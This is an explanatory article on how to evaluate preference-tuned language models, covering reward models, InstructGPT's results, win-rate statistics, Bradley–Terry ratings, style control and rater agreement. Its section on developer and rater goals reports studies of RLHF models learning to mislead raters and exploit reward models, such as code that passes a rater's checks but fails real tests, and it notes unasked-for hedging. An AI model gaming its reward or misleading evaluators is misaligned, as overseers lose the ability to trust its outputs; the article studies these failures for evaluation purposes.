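# Measuring whether RLHF worked: human intent, safety and task performance

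## What a preference-tuned model is meant to achieve

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning model, usually a language model, to produce outputs that score well on a reward derived from human judgments. Researchers first applied it to simulated robots and Atari games, where a person compared two clips of the program's behaviour and picked the better one. OpenAI later applied it to language models, at first to summarise text and by 2022 to follow instructions in general. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were all trained with some version of it. RLHF suits goals that are hard to specify in code but easy to recognise, such as writing a good condolence letter, because most people can say which of two letters they would rather receive.

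If nobody could write down the goal before training, evaluators have no ready standard for judging the finished model. The obvious substitute, asking people again which output they prefer, relies on the same kind of judgment that the model was trained to satisfy. Evaluators of a preference-tuned model (one trained with RLHF or a related method) must therefore first decide what the model should be good at, and for whom.

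### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining on a very large body of text teaches a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A model trained only in this way continues a prompt when a user would expect an answer. When researchers showed GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, a few lines of code and asked what a list in the code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the three-step method that turned GPT-3 into a family of assistants named InstructGPT, and this method became the standard form of RLHF.

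RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to a sample of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and the model trains to imitate them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives two reasons to continue training after this step: good demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have one correct form to imitate. People also find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

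Those comparisons feed the second step, the training of a reward model. For InstructGPT, raters ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A separate neural network, typically a language model whose final layer gives way to a single numerical output, then learned to assign each response a score *r* that reproduces the rankings. The assumption behind the training is that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

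P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change any prediction. A reward of 3.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and scores from different reward models are not directly comparable.

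In the third step the model answers fresh prompts, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the model towards answers that score higher. No human looks at these answers. Because the reward model is only an approximation, developers subtract a penalty for straying from the supervised model, so that the quantity to maximise becomes

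r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training answers prompt *x* with *y*, π_SFT is the same probability under the supervised model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Liu and colleagues warn that, without the penalty, the model may drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's weaknesses but are no better otherwise.

Current practice mixes this recipe with newer ones. Direct preference optimisation, which *WildTrace* (2026) counts among the typical parts of post-training, raises the probability of preferred answers without a separate reward model. AI feedback, a trend that *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) charts, replaces some human judgments with a model's. For tasks such as mathematics and code, a program checks the outcome. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, explains the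 appeal of program-checked rewards by noting that a learned judge can be "flattered, padded, and fooled".

### What developers want, what raters approve and what training rewards

Preference tuning involves three quantities, and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives each its own symbol. The true objective (R*) is what the developers want from the model, such as correct answers that serve the user's purpose. Rater approval (R^human) is what people say is good, given their limited time, knowledge and attention. The trained reward (R^train) is the automatic score that training increases, usually the output of a reward model. Training can raise both the trained reward and rater approval while the true objective stays the same.

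The closest practical approximation to the true objective is the judgment of a group of experts with no time limit. That is too expensive for routine use, so developers rely on ordinary raters. Because no team of raters could score every answer that a training run generates, developers train a reward model to do the scoring. The reward model learns the raters' mistakes and adds errors of its own.

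Suppose a user asks for a short program that finds the largest number in a list. The model writes one that starts with a "best so far" of zero and replaces it whenever it finds a bigger number. A rater with a few minutes to spare tests it on 3, 8, 5 and on 12, 7, gets the right answer both times, and approves it. A reward model trained on many such ratings also scores the program highly, because it is tidy and resembles others that raters liked. The user then runs it on a list of January temperatures, all below zero, and it returns zero, which is not in the list. The program is wrong even though rater approval and the trained reward are both high.

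Wen and colleagues found real programs of this kind. Their coding experiment rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which stood in for the simple checks that their raters tended to write. In one case, the program written by the model after RLHF passed every test the rater devised but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, whereas the program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of them. Researchers disagree about how often ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found, among other faults, that roughly a third of the programming problems reached the model with their ends cut off. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute the size of the reported effect. Their criticism does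 not affect the distinction between the three quantities.

Programming is also an easy case to evaluate, because a long enough list of tests comes close to the true objective. No such tests exist for a condolence letter, and evaluators of open-ended writing often have little besides approval to go on. This is where they are most tempted to treat approval as the goal.

### Intent match, safety and task performance

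Developers want several things from a preference-tuned model, so even a perfect measure of the true objective would not be a single number. Intent match is how well an output satisfies what the user wanted, including unstated requirements. For example, someone who asks for a polite reply to an email does not expect the model to make up a prior engagement. Safety concerns harm to the user or anyone else, whether or not the user asked for the harmful output. Task performance is how well the model does on problems with a checkable answer, such as reading comprehension, translation, mathematics or code.

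A model can improve on one of these goals while getting worse on another. A model that follows every instruction matches user intent very well, but it will also write a threatening letter when asked. One that says almost nothing is harmless but unhelpful. Ouyang and colleagues found a mild version of this conflict when they compared models on prompts likely to draw out toxic text. The model with supervised fine-tuning alone was the least toxic, but raters also liked its outputs least, possibly because they were very short or degenerate.

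The best-known shorthand for the goals is "helpful, honest, harmless", from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Amanda Askell and colleagues. As Ouyang and colleagues paraphrase it, a helpful model helps users solve their task, an honest one does not fabricate information or mislead, and a harmless one causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment. *Code Red!* (2025), a study of language models in programming, still calls this a prominent framework. For measurement, "helpful" corresponds roughly to intent match and "harmless" to safety. Honesty is harder to match to a measure, because a strict test would compare what a model states with what it "believes". Ouyang and colleagues saw no way to read off a model's beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead, meaning whether its statements are true.

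The goal for task performance is mostly to preserve it. The alignment tax is the task performance that a model loses as a side effect of alignment training. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Some authors use the term more broadly, and *Code Red!* distinguishes the performance tax from the extra resources that alignment consumes and the delay it causes before release. Ouyang and colleagues worried that if an aligned model performs worse, people have a reason to use an unaligned one instead.

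### Whose intent counts

The user writes the request, but a company that builds a product on the model has its own purposes, and the person who grades the answer is usually a third party. InstructGPT's raters had not written the prompts and could not see their context, so they might infer an intention the user never had. Users and companies can also want different things. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

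*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the public document that sets out how the company currently intends its models to behave. The Model Spec centers on a "chain of command" that gives every instruction a level of authority. Hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions, take priority over anything a developer or user asks, so a model should refuse to help with a bomb no matter who asks. Defaults have less authority, and people can override them. For example, a user who asks for a comic insult should generally get one, despite a default policy against abuse.

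A written standard for model behavior changes what counts as an error in an evaluation. In one example from such a standard, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should provide the plan, and it breaks the rules if it first demands an ethical justification. A rater with strong feelings about smoking could easily prefer the answer that demands one. Without a written standard, that preference would count as evidence of a better match to human intent.

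Even with a standard to follow, OpenAI concedes, the assistant rarely has information about a user's full situation or what the answer is for. OpenAI also describes the Model Spec as partly a target that its released models do not yet fully meet.

### The InstructGPT evaluation of 2022

The InstructGPT study evaluated together how well models followed human intent, how safe they were and how well they performed tasks, and later evaluations have kept much of its structure. Its models are long obsolete, but its design is still instructive, including its weaknesses.

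Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test that checked, among other things, how well candidates spotted sensitive content and how closely they agreed with the researchers. The contractors wrote the demonstrations, ranked the outputs for the reward model and did the main evaluation. Because the models might have merely learned the tastes of their own graders, the researchers used test prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They also had a separate set of raters, who had produced no training data, repeat the comparisons. People had written many of the prompts with InstructGPT in mind, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers also tested on prompts that customers had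 sent to GPT-3.

On intent match, raters preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points. When GPT-3 was given a "few-shot" prompt, a prefix carefully chosen to make it follow instructions, raters preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time, plus or minus 4 points. The second comparison is fairer because a better prompt alone could have produced part of the gain. Raters even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times its size. The separate raters favoured InstructGPT about as often as the contractors did.

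Raters also answered narrower questions about each output, such as whether it kept to an explicit length limit. On tasks where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, such as summarization, InstructGPT invented content in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. InstructGPT's gains on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common falsehoods, were small but significant when people graded the answers, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse there than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Two of the benchmark's creators pointed out that its automatic metrics had overstated the improvement.

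The safety results were weaker. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when instructed to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The training had made the model more obedient, whether the instruction was to be respectful or toxic. InstructGPT showed no clear improvement on two datasets that test for social bias by comparing the probabilities a model gives to paired sentences, and the instruction to be respectful made measured bias slightly worse.

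At first, performance fell on public benchmarks of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) and translation from French. The researchers called this an alignment tax. To reduce it, they mixed in pretraining updates, so that with each step towards higher reward the model also took a step towards predicting ordinary pretraining text. This reduced all the declines and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's without reducing raters' preference for the model, though scores on DROP, SQuAD and translation remained below GPT-3's. A heavier penalty for moving away from the supervised model worked less well.

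Benchmarks were a poor guide to what customers valued. In 78% of comparisons, raters preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on FLAN, a large collection of public benchmark tasks rewritten as instructions. Such collections focus on classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of customers' use of the models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

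A change in the raters' priorities complicates the headline figure. When labelling the training data, raters put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The evaluation therefore measured the models against priorities that the training data did not express, which made it a harder and arguably more honest test than one using the training criterion.

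The rating instructions could also affect the model in unintended ways. When someone asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the outcome could not be predicted accurately. The researchers suspected that the model hedged like this because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain facts, and the reward model had learned to do the same.

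Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligned the models to a specific group of people, mostly their raters and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". The researchers had written the rating instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. The prompts came from customers, most of whom OpenAI had admitted from a waiting list. That list began with OpenAI's own employees, which tilted the group towards the company's networks. Of the 19 raters who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and none was over 64. To save money, the researchers had only one rater judge most comparisons, so the data seldom showed where a second person would have chosen differently.

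## Running a human comparison and computing a win rate

InstructGPT's scores of 85% and 71% against GPT-3 are win rates, meaning the share of side-by-side comparisons that a model wins, with each tie counting as half a win. For each comparison, an evaluator sends the same prompt to two models, shows both answers to a person and records which one the person prefers. The best-known project of this kind is Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Visitors enter their own prompts, read answers from two unnamed models and vote, and the site ranks the models by those votes. A company testing its own model usually uses a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons, and how it sets them up can change the win rate by many percentage points.

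### Setting up the comparison

A win rate is measured against a baseline, so the first step is to choose one. The pre-RLHF model is the natural baseline for measuring what the training did, because the two versions are otherwise the same. It is often weak, however, so it should be given the best prompt the team can write. Comparing against the last release shows whether users would gain from an upgrade, but this baseline changes with every release, and a series of narrow wins over successive releases does not show how far the newest model is ahead of the oldest. A fixed reference model makes results from different months comparable, but once new models beat it nearly every time, it can no longer distinguish between them. If a team can use two baselines, the pre-RLHF model and the last release are a good pair.

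The prompts should come from real conversations with the product that were not used in training. Even then, logs overrepresent the people who chose to use the service. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming. More than a thousand were only greetings, and the question of how many times the letter *r* occurs in "strawberry" appeared 205 times with small changes of wording. Model rankings also varied with the topic. An evaluator can remove near-duplicates, draw a set number of prompts from each type of use, and weight the results by how common each type is among the product's own customers.

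The people who wrote the prompts are the best judges of whether a response matches their intent, because they know what they wanted. Paid raters have to guess at the writer's purpose, but they can follow written criteria and take time to check facts. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Nathan Lambert mentions another reason to have different people write the prompts and rate the responses: people may reward answers that agree with what they wrote in the prompt. Lambert adds that this separation is hardly practical for long conversations, since someone has to reply to the model as it goes along.

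Raters should not know which model wrote which answer, because their opinion of a company may influence their votes. Arena shows the models' names only after the vote. The evaluator should also discard comparisons in which an answer names the model's maker.

The software should also decide at random which answer appears on the left. If the new model always appeared there, a habit of favouring the left-hand answer would look like a preference for the new model. On May 12, 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported such a bias in votes from comparisons it had inserted into ordinary one-model chats. These voters also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies, and Arena corrected for both biases in its statistical model. But the left-hand answer had no advantage in the votes that Jung and colleagues studied, where it won 35.8% of the time and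 the right-hand answer won 36.7%.

Some evaluators force a choice in every comparison, for example with the early eight-point preference scale Lambert describes, which has no midpoint. Many of those choices may be nearly random, though. Arena's voters picked a winner in 79% of the comparisons that began with a bare greeting, where the two answers often barely differed. Offering "tie" and "both are bad" as options is better. Together they made up 27.5% of the votes in Jung and colleagues' data. The evaluator should also report the "both are bad" share separately, because two models that fail together on a third of all prompts can have the same win rate against each other as two models that never fail.

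Finally, a few comparisons should have an obvious right answer, to catch people who click without reading. In the RSI Arena study, which compared models that AI agents had trained, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted pairs with one off-topic answer, and voters passed 100 of the 102 checks. The researchers still discarded nearly a quarter of the ordinary votes, partly because some voters had answered too quickly to have read both answers. Evaluators should set the rules for discarding votes before looking at the results, because rules chosen afterwards can favour either model.

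### The win rate and its margin of error

Suppose a company compares its preference-tuned model with the last release on 500 prompts, each judged once by a different person. The new model wins 270 comparisons, ties 60 and loses 170.

Win rate = (270 + ½ × 60) / 500 = 300 / 500 = 60%

To find the margin of error, we score each comparison 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The average of these scores is the win rate, 0.60. The average of their squares is (270 × 1 + 60 × ¼) / 500 = 0.57, so the variance of the scores is 0.57 − 0.60² = 0.21.

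Standard error = √(0.21 / 500) ≈ 0.02, or about 2 percentage points

95% interval = 60 ± 1.96 × 2.05 ≈ 56% to 64%

The whole interval lies above 50%, so luck in the choice of prompts and raters is a poor explanation for the lead. Dropping ties would change the win rate slightly, to 270 out of 440, or 61%, so the company should state how it handled them.

Precision improves with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the width of this interval would take 2,000 comparisons. A win rate of 52% would also need about 2,000 comparisons for its interval to exclude 50%. Leads that small are common when a company compares one release with the next.

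The calculation assumes that the 500 votes are independent. Votes on the same prompt are not, because an answer that is clearly better on one prompt will tend to win all the votes there. If *m* people vote on each prompt and the correlation between their votes is ρ, the variance of the win rate grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the company had collected its 500 votes by asking five people about each of 100 prompts, with a correlation of 0.3 between votes on the same prompt. The factor is then 2.2, the standard error rises to 3 points, and the interval widens to between 54% and 66%. The 500 votes carry about as much information as 227 independent ones.

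Votes from the same rater are also correlated, since one person may consistently prefer brief answers and another detailed ones. Even a weak correlation matters when a few people cast most of the votes. If ten raters cast 50 votes each with a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45 and the interval runs from about 53% to 67%.

The bootstrap is a common way to handle both problems. The evaluator draws many new samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the win rate for each. The spread of these win rates gives the interval. Each draw must take a whole prompt or a whole rater, with all its votes, because drawing single votes would repeat the false assumption that votes are independent. For a fixed budget, spreading the votes over many prompts and many raters gives the narrowest interval, though the evaluator still needs some repeated votes to measure how much raters agree.

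### Rating many models with Bradley–Terry

A direct win rate covers one pair of models, and comparing 30 models in this way would take 435 pairings. The Bradley–Terry model turns votes from many pairs into one rating per model, even if some pairs never meet. It has the same form as the reward-model formula in the previous section, with whole models in place of single answers. On the scale that Arena uses, the probability that model A beats model B is

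P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, a standard calculation known as logistic regression. The 400, and a constant of 1,000 that Arena adds to every rating, only make the numbers resemble chess ratings.

For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−100/400) is 0.562 and 1 / 1.562 is 0.64, so the higher-rated model should win about 64% of the time. A gap of 50 points corresponds to a 57% win rate, 200 points to 76%, and 400 points to 91%. Conversely, the invented company's 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 70 points, with an interval from 42 to 100.

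The Bradley–Terry model also predicts results for pairs that nobody has compared. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives the example of a model A that beats B 60% of the time, while B beats C 70% of the time. The formula then predicts that A beats C about 78% of the time. Real preferences may not fit this formula. Programmers might favour one model and novelists another, and a single rating would then depend on the mix of people who voted.

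Small differences in rating can look large when a website turns them into ranks. Hays, Li and colleagues note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) that the top model on Arena then beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. That win rate corresponds to a gap of 56 rating points over 19 places, or about three points per place, so a ten-point error in a model's rating could move it several places. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" next to each rank, giving the best and worst positions consistent with the models' margins of error.

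### Length, formatting and style control

Raters tend to prefer long answers with headings, lists and bold text. In Huang and colleagues' study, for instance, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that named a winner. A model can therefore gain votes by padding its answers. Style control is a statistical adjustment that removes the effect of length and formatting from the ratings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced it there by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

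P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz)

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the reward-model formula, and β is a model's strength, the same quantity as R on a different scale. The style difference *z* comes from the lengths of the two answers in tokens, L_A and L_B:

z = standardised value of (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B)

Dividing by the total length makes the difference proportional. A 20-token difference becomes 0.02 before standardising for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The regression estimates γ together with the strengths, so each model's strength reflects only the preference for its answers that length does not explain. The formula includes the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages in the same way, each with its own coefficient.

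LMSYS's coefficient for length was 0.249. For two equally strong models, a length difference of one standard deviation raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, an advantage of about 43 rating points. Once length was in the model, formatting mattered far less, with coefficients of 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Adjusting for length and formatting changed the rankings considerably. Grok-2-mini fell from sixth place to eighteenth and GPT-4o-mini from sixth to eleventh, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025.

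Evidence that style can mislead raters supports this correction. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed, machine-generated answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Correcting for length can also make a measurement harder to manipulate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), a version of an automated benchmark, estimates what the preference would have been if both answers had been equally long. This raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

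Lambert argues in *Beyond "Just Style"* that style is part of what readers value and is hard to separate from the information. Someone repairing a bicycle can follow a numbered list of steps more easily than the same steps in a long paragraph. Lambert's example of a successful trade-off is Starling Beta, a 2024 model that climbed ten places in Arena. Its answers grew longer with preference tuning, in a way that helped readers. Lambert also thinks many developers went too far, producing verbose models that scored well on automated chat tests but attracted few users.

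Style control cannot separate useful length from padding. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and gave the example of a reasoning problem, where a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better. The regression may then credit length with some of the explanation's benefit. Arena gave the same warning about a later adjustment for the sentiment of answers. The evaluator could get stronger evidence from an experiment, either by showing some raters an answer with its formatting and others the same words as plain text, or by having an editor cut the padding from the longer answer and checking whether it still wins.

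Without such an experiment, both win rates are worth reporting. If the invented company's win rate fell from 60% to 51% after style control, the next step would be to read a sample of the long answers that won and judge whether the extra text helped. The company would also need a fair number of votes to estimate the adjustment precisely. From 795 votes, Huang and colleagues estimated a length coefficient of 0.169, with an interval from just below zero to 0.370.

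### The case for win rate as the central measure

Zhang and Ranganath argue that researchers should understand all of preference learning through win rate, and they support this with a proof. They start from the contents of a preference dataset, namely prompts, pairs of answers and a record of which answer people preferred. They then set two conditions for any score that evaluates a model on such data. When there is only one prompt and one answer from each side, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's answer. When there are many, the score must weight each prompt by how often it occurs and each answer by how often the model or its opponent produces it. Zhang and Ranganath prove that the only scores that meet both conditions have the form

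Average of h(P(y preferred to y₀ | x))

The average runs over prompts *x*, the model's answers *y* and the baseline's answers *y₀*, and *h* is any increasing function. If *h* leaves the probability unchanged, the result is the ordinary win rate.

Some popular alternatives fail these conditions. Ranking accuracy measures how often a model correctly orders two stored answers, but the model might almost never write either one. The training loss in direct preference optimisation has a similar weakness, because it can improve while the win rate does not. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend measuring win rates at checkpoints during such training instead of relying on the loss.

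The proof concerns scores based only on preference data, which reflect whether an answer is true or dangerous only if raters notice and vote accordingly. It therefore supports win rate as a measure of rater approval, but doesn't establish how closely approval matches the true objective. Zhang and Ranganath also show that RLHF optimises a form of win rate. A high win rate after RLHF is thus good evidence that training achieved what it optimised for, but weaker evidence that this was the right objective.

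A win rate also depends on the prompts, the opponent and the raters, so the same model can score 60% in one study and 45% in another without either study being wrong. Every vote also counts equally, whether the losing answer had a clumsy sentence or recommended a fatal dose of a medicine. If the invented company's model gave dangerous advice in five of its 500 comparisons and lost all five as a result, its win rate would fall by at most one percentage point.

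### Chatbot Arena and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Customers, investors and technology companies treat Arena's rankings as a sign of quality, so developers have a reason to aim for high rankings. In April 2025 Arena said that the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick it had ranked was a "customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena added the publicly released version separately and tightened its policy.

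Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one model. Several of them disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They combined data on two million comparisons and 243 models, and found that some companies tested many variants in private and published only the one they chose. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google had ten between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

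Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result. Suppose a company submits several identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1200, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. The measured ratings differ only by chance, so the highest belongs to the luckiest copy. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest rating will on average be as follows.

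| Copies tested | Average highest rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 |
| 10 | 1215 |
| 27 | 1220 |
| 50 | 1222 |

If places are three points apart, submitting ten copies would move the company up about five places with no improvement in the model. Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

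Arena replied that the margins of error of these two scores overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only its best result exploits that noise. Arena's objection to the paper's estimate of the inflation is stronger. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena pointed out that the gain depended on a spread between variants that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. Arena itself estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

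Larger gains are possible if the variants really differ. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error is still 10. The highest-scoring of ten variants will then measure about 34 points above the average variant. About 27 of those points are real and will remain when new votes come in, while the other 7 are luck. Arena considers the real part a benefit, since testing helped the company find its best model. Singh and colleagues worry that companies with many private tests will find the model that best suits Arena's voters, which may not be the best model in general.

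The other main complaint was about access to data. A company whose model takes part in comparisons can collect visitors' prompts and train on them. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. To measure how much such data helps, they fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of examples. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%.

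Arena objected that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment did not show a gain with human voters. It also said the paper had counted too few open models, and put their share on the site at 40.9%. The two sides differ mostly in which models they call open. Singh and colleagues' revised paper lists 29.7% for open-weight models and a separate 8.9% for fully open-source ones, and the total of 38.6% is close to Arena's figure. Arena also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for and that Cohere itself had tested nine models since January 2025.

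Private testing continues under somewhat tighter rules. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several variants before release, and Arena privately shares the results and conversation data with them. If a developer then releases one of those models, its score is preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. Hays and colleagues agree that private testing gives no advantage from luck if the public score uses only new votes.

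New votes do not help when a company openly releases several near-identical models and benefits from whichever ranks highest. In simulations based on Arena's ratings, Hays and colleagues found that a single extra copy could raise some models by seven places or more. They propose that each company rank its own models before it knows how they will score. Each model's score is then capped at the lowest measured score among the models its company ranked above it, so a copy that scores well by luck cannot outrank the company's first choice.

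A team working in private can make the same mistake when it chooses between checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different points in training. Suppose it compares ten checkpoints with the last release, using 500 fresh comparisons for each, and none is actually better. The highest of the ten win rates will still average about 53%, and there is about a 22% chance that at least one checkpoint will have an interval entirely above 50%. The team can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and then measuring its win rate on another, with new votes.

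## Checking whether raters' judgments are consistent

The margin of error around a win rate accounts for chance in which prompts and raters the evaluator sampled, but it doesn't show whether the raters' judgments are consistent. A rater might prefer answer A on Monday and B on Thursday, while a colleague prefers B both times. Evaluators therefore measure consistency in two ways. Agreement between raters is how often different people give the same verdict on the same pair of answers. Test-retest reliability is how often one person gives the same verdict when judging a pair again without seeing their earlier verdict.

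### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who decide by tossing coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of comparisons on which two raters agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater picks each option. Suppose two raters agree on 73% of comparisons and each picks the new model half the time. By chance, they would both pick the new model in 25% of comparisons and both pick the old one in another 25%, so p_e is 0.50.

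κ = (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. These raters' kappa was 0.46, meaning they achieved 46% of the possible improvement over chance. If both had picked the new model 80% of the time, they would agree by chance on 68% of comparisons, and the same 73% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.16. Correcting for chance matters most for labels such as "harmful", because two careless raters who call almost everything harmless will almost always agree.

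Fleiss's kappa measures agreement beyond chance among more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing ratings. On a graded scale, a weighted kappa counts the difference between "slightly better" and "much better" as a smaller disagreement than votes for opposite answers.

Ties can make agreement look worse than it is. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, human raters gave the same verdict 44% of the time but preferred opposite sides in 10% of cases. In the rest, one rater saw a tie where the other had a preference. An evaluator who allows ties should report both the rate of identical verdicts and the rate of opposite ones.

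The same agreement rate can also result from either mistakes or real differences in preference. Suppose every rater picks the generally preferred answer 84% of the time and picks the other by mistake 16% of the time. Two such raters agree on 73% of comparisons, and a majority vote of three finds the preferred answer 93% of the time. Now suppose raters make no mistakes, but on each pair 84% of people firmly prefer one answer and 16% firmly prefer the other. Two raters again agree 73% of the time, but collecting more votes doesn't change the minority's preference. Asking the same raters to judge the same pairs again separates the two cases, because raters in the first case would repeat their own choices 73% of the time, while those in the second would always repeat them.

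Human raters sometimes change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they were well placed to know what they had wanted. When ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. They repeated 73.9% of their "much better" judgments but only 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones. The sample is small, and the 68% figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, but the results suggest that a slight preference is weak evidence of what even that rater prefers.

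### Noise, different readings and different values

Reward-model training usually treats disagreement between raters as random error around one correct answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Diverging Preferences* by examining individual votes on some 22,000 pairs of answers in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters clearly disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

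The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely reasons, often more than one per pair. Length contributed to 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. About a fifth of the disputes came from vague prompts. When one user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one answer described the server in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited. Factual errors and broken outputs contributed to only 14% of disputes in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers also had to use judgment to sort the reasons, and their own labels agreed with a kappa of just under 0.6.

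How to fix inconsistent judgments depends on their cause. If raters rushed or the two responses were close in quality, collecting more votes per pair reduces the noise, and so does having raters work more slowly. Extra votes do little when raters understand the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. The evaluator can define the word with examples or replace it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer is accurate and whether it follows the requested format. If the prompt is vague, the evaluator should add the missing context or give raters a rule on whether the model should ask for clarification.

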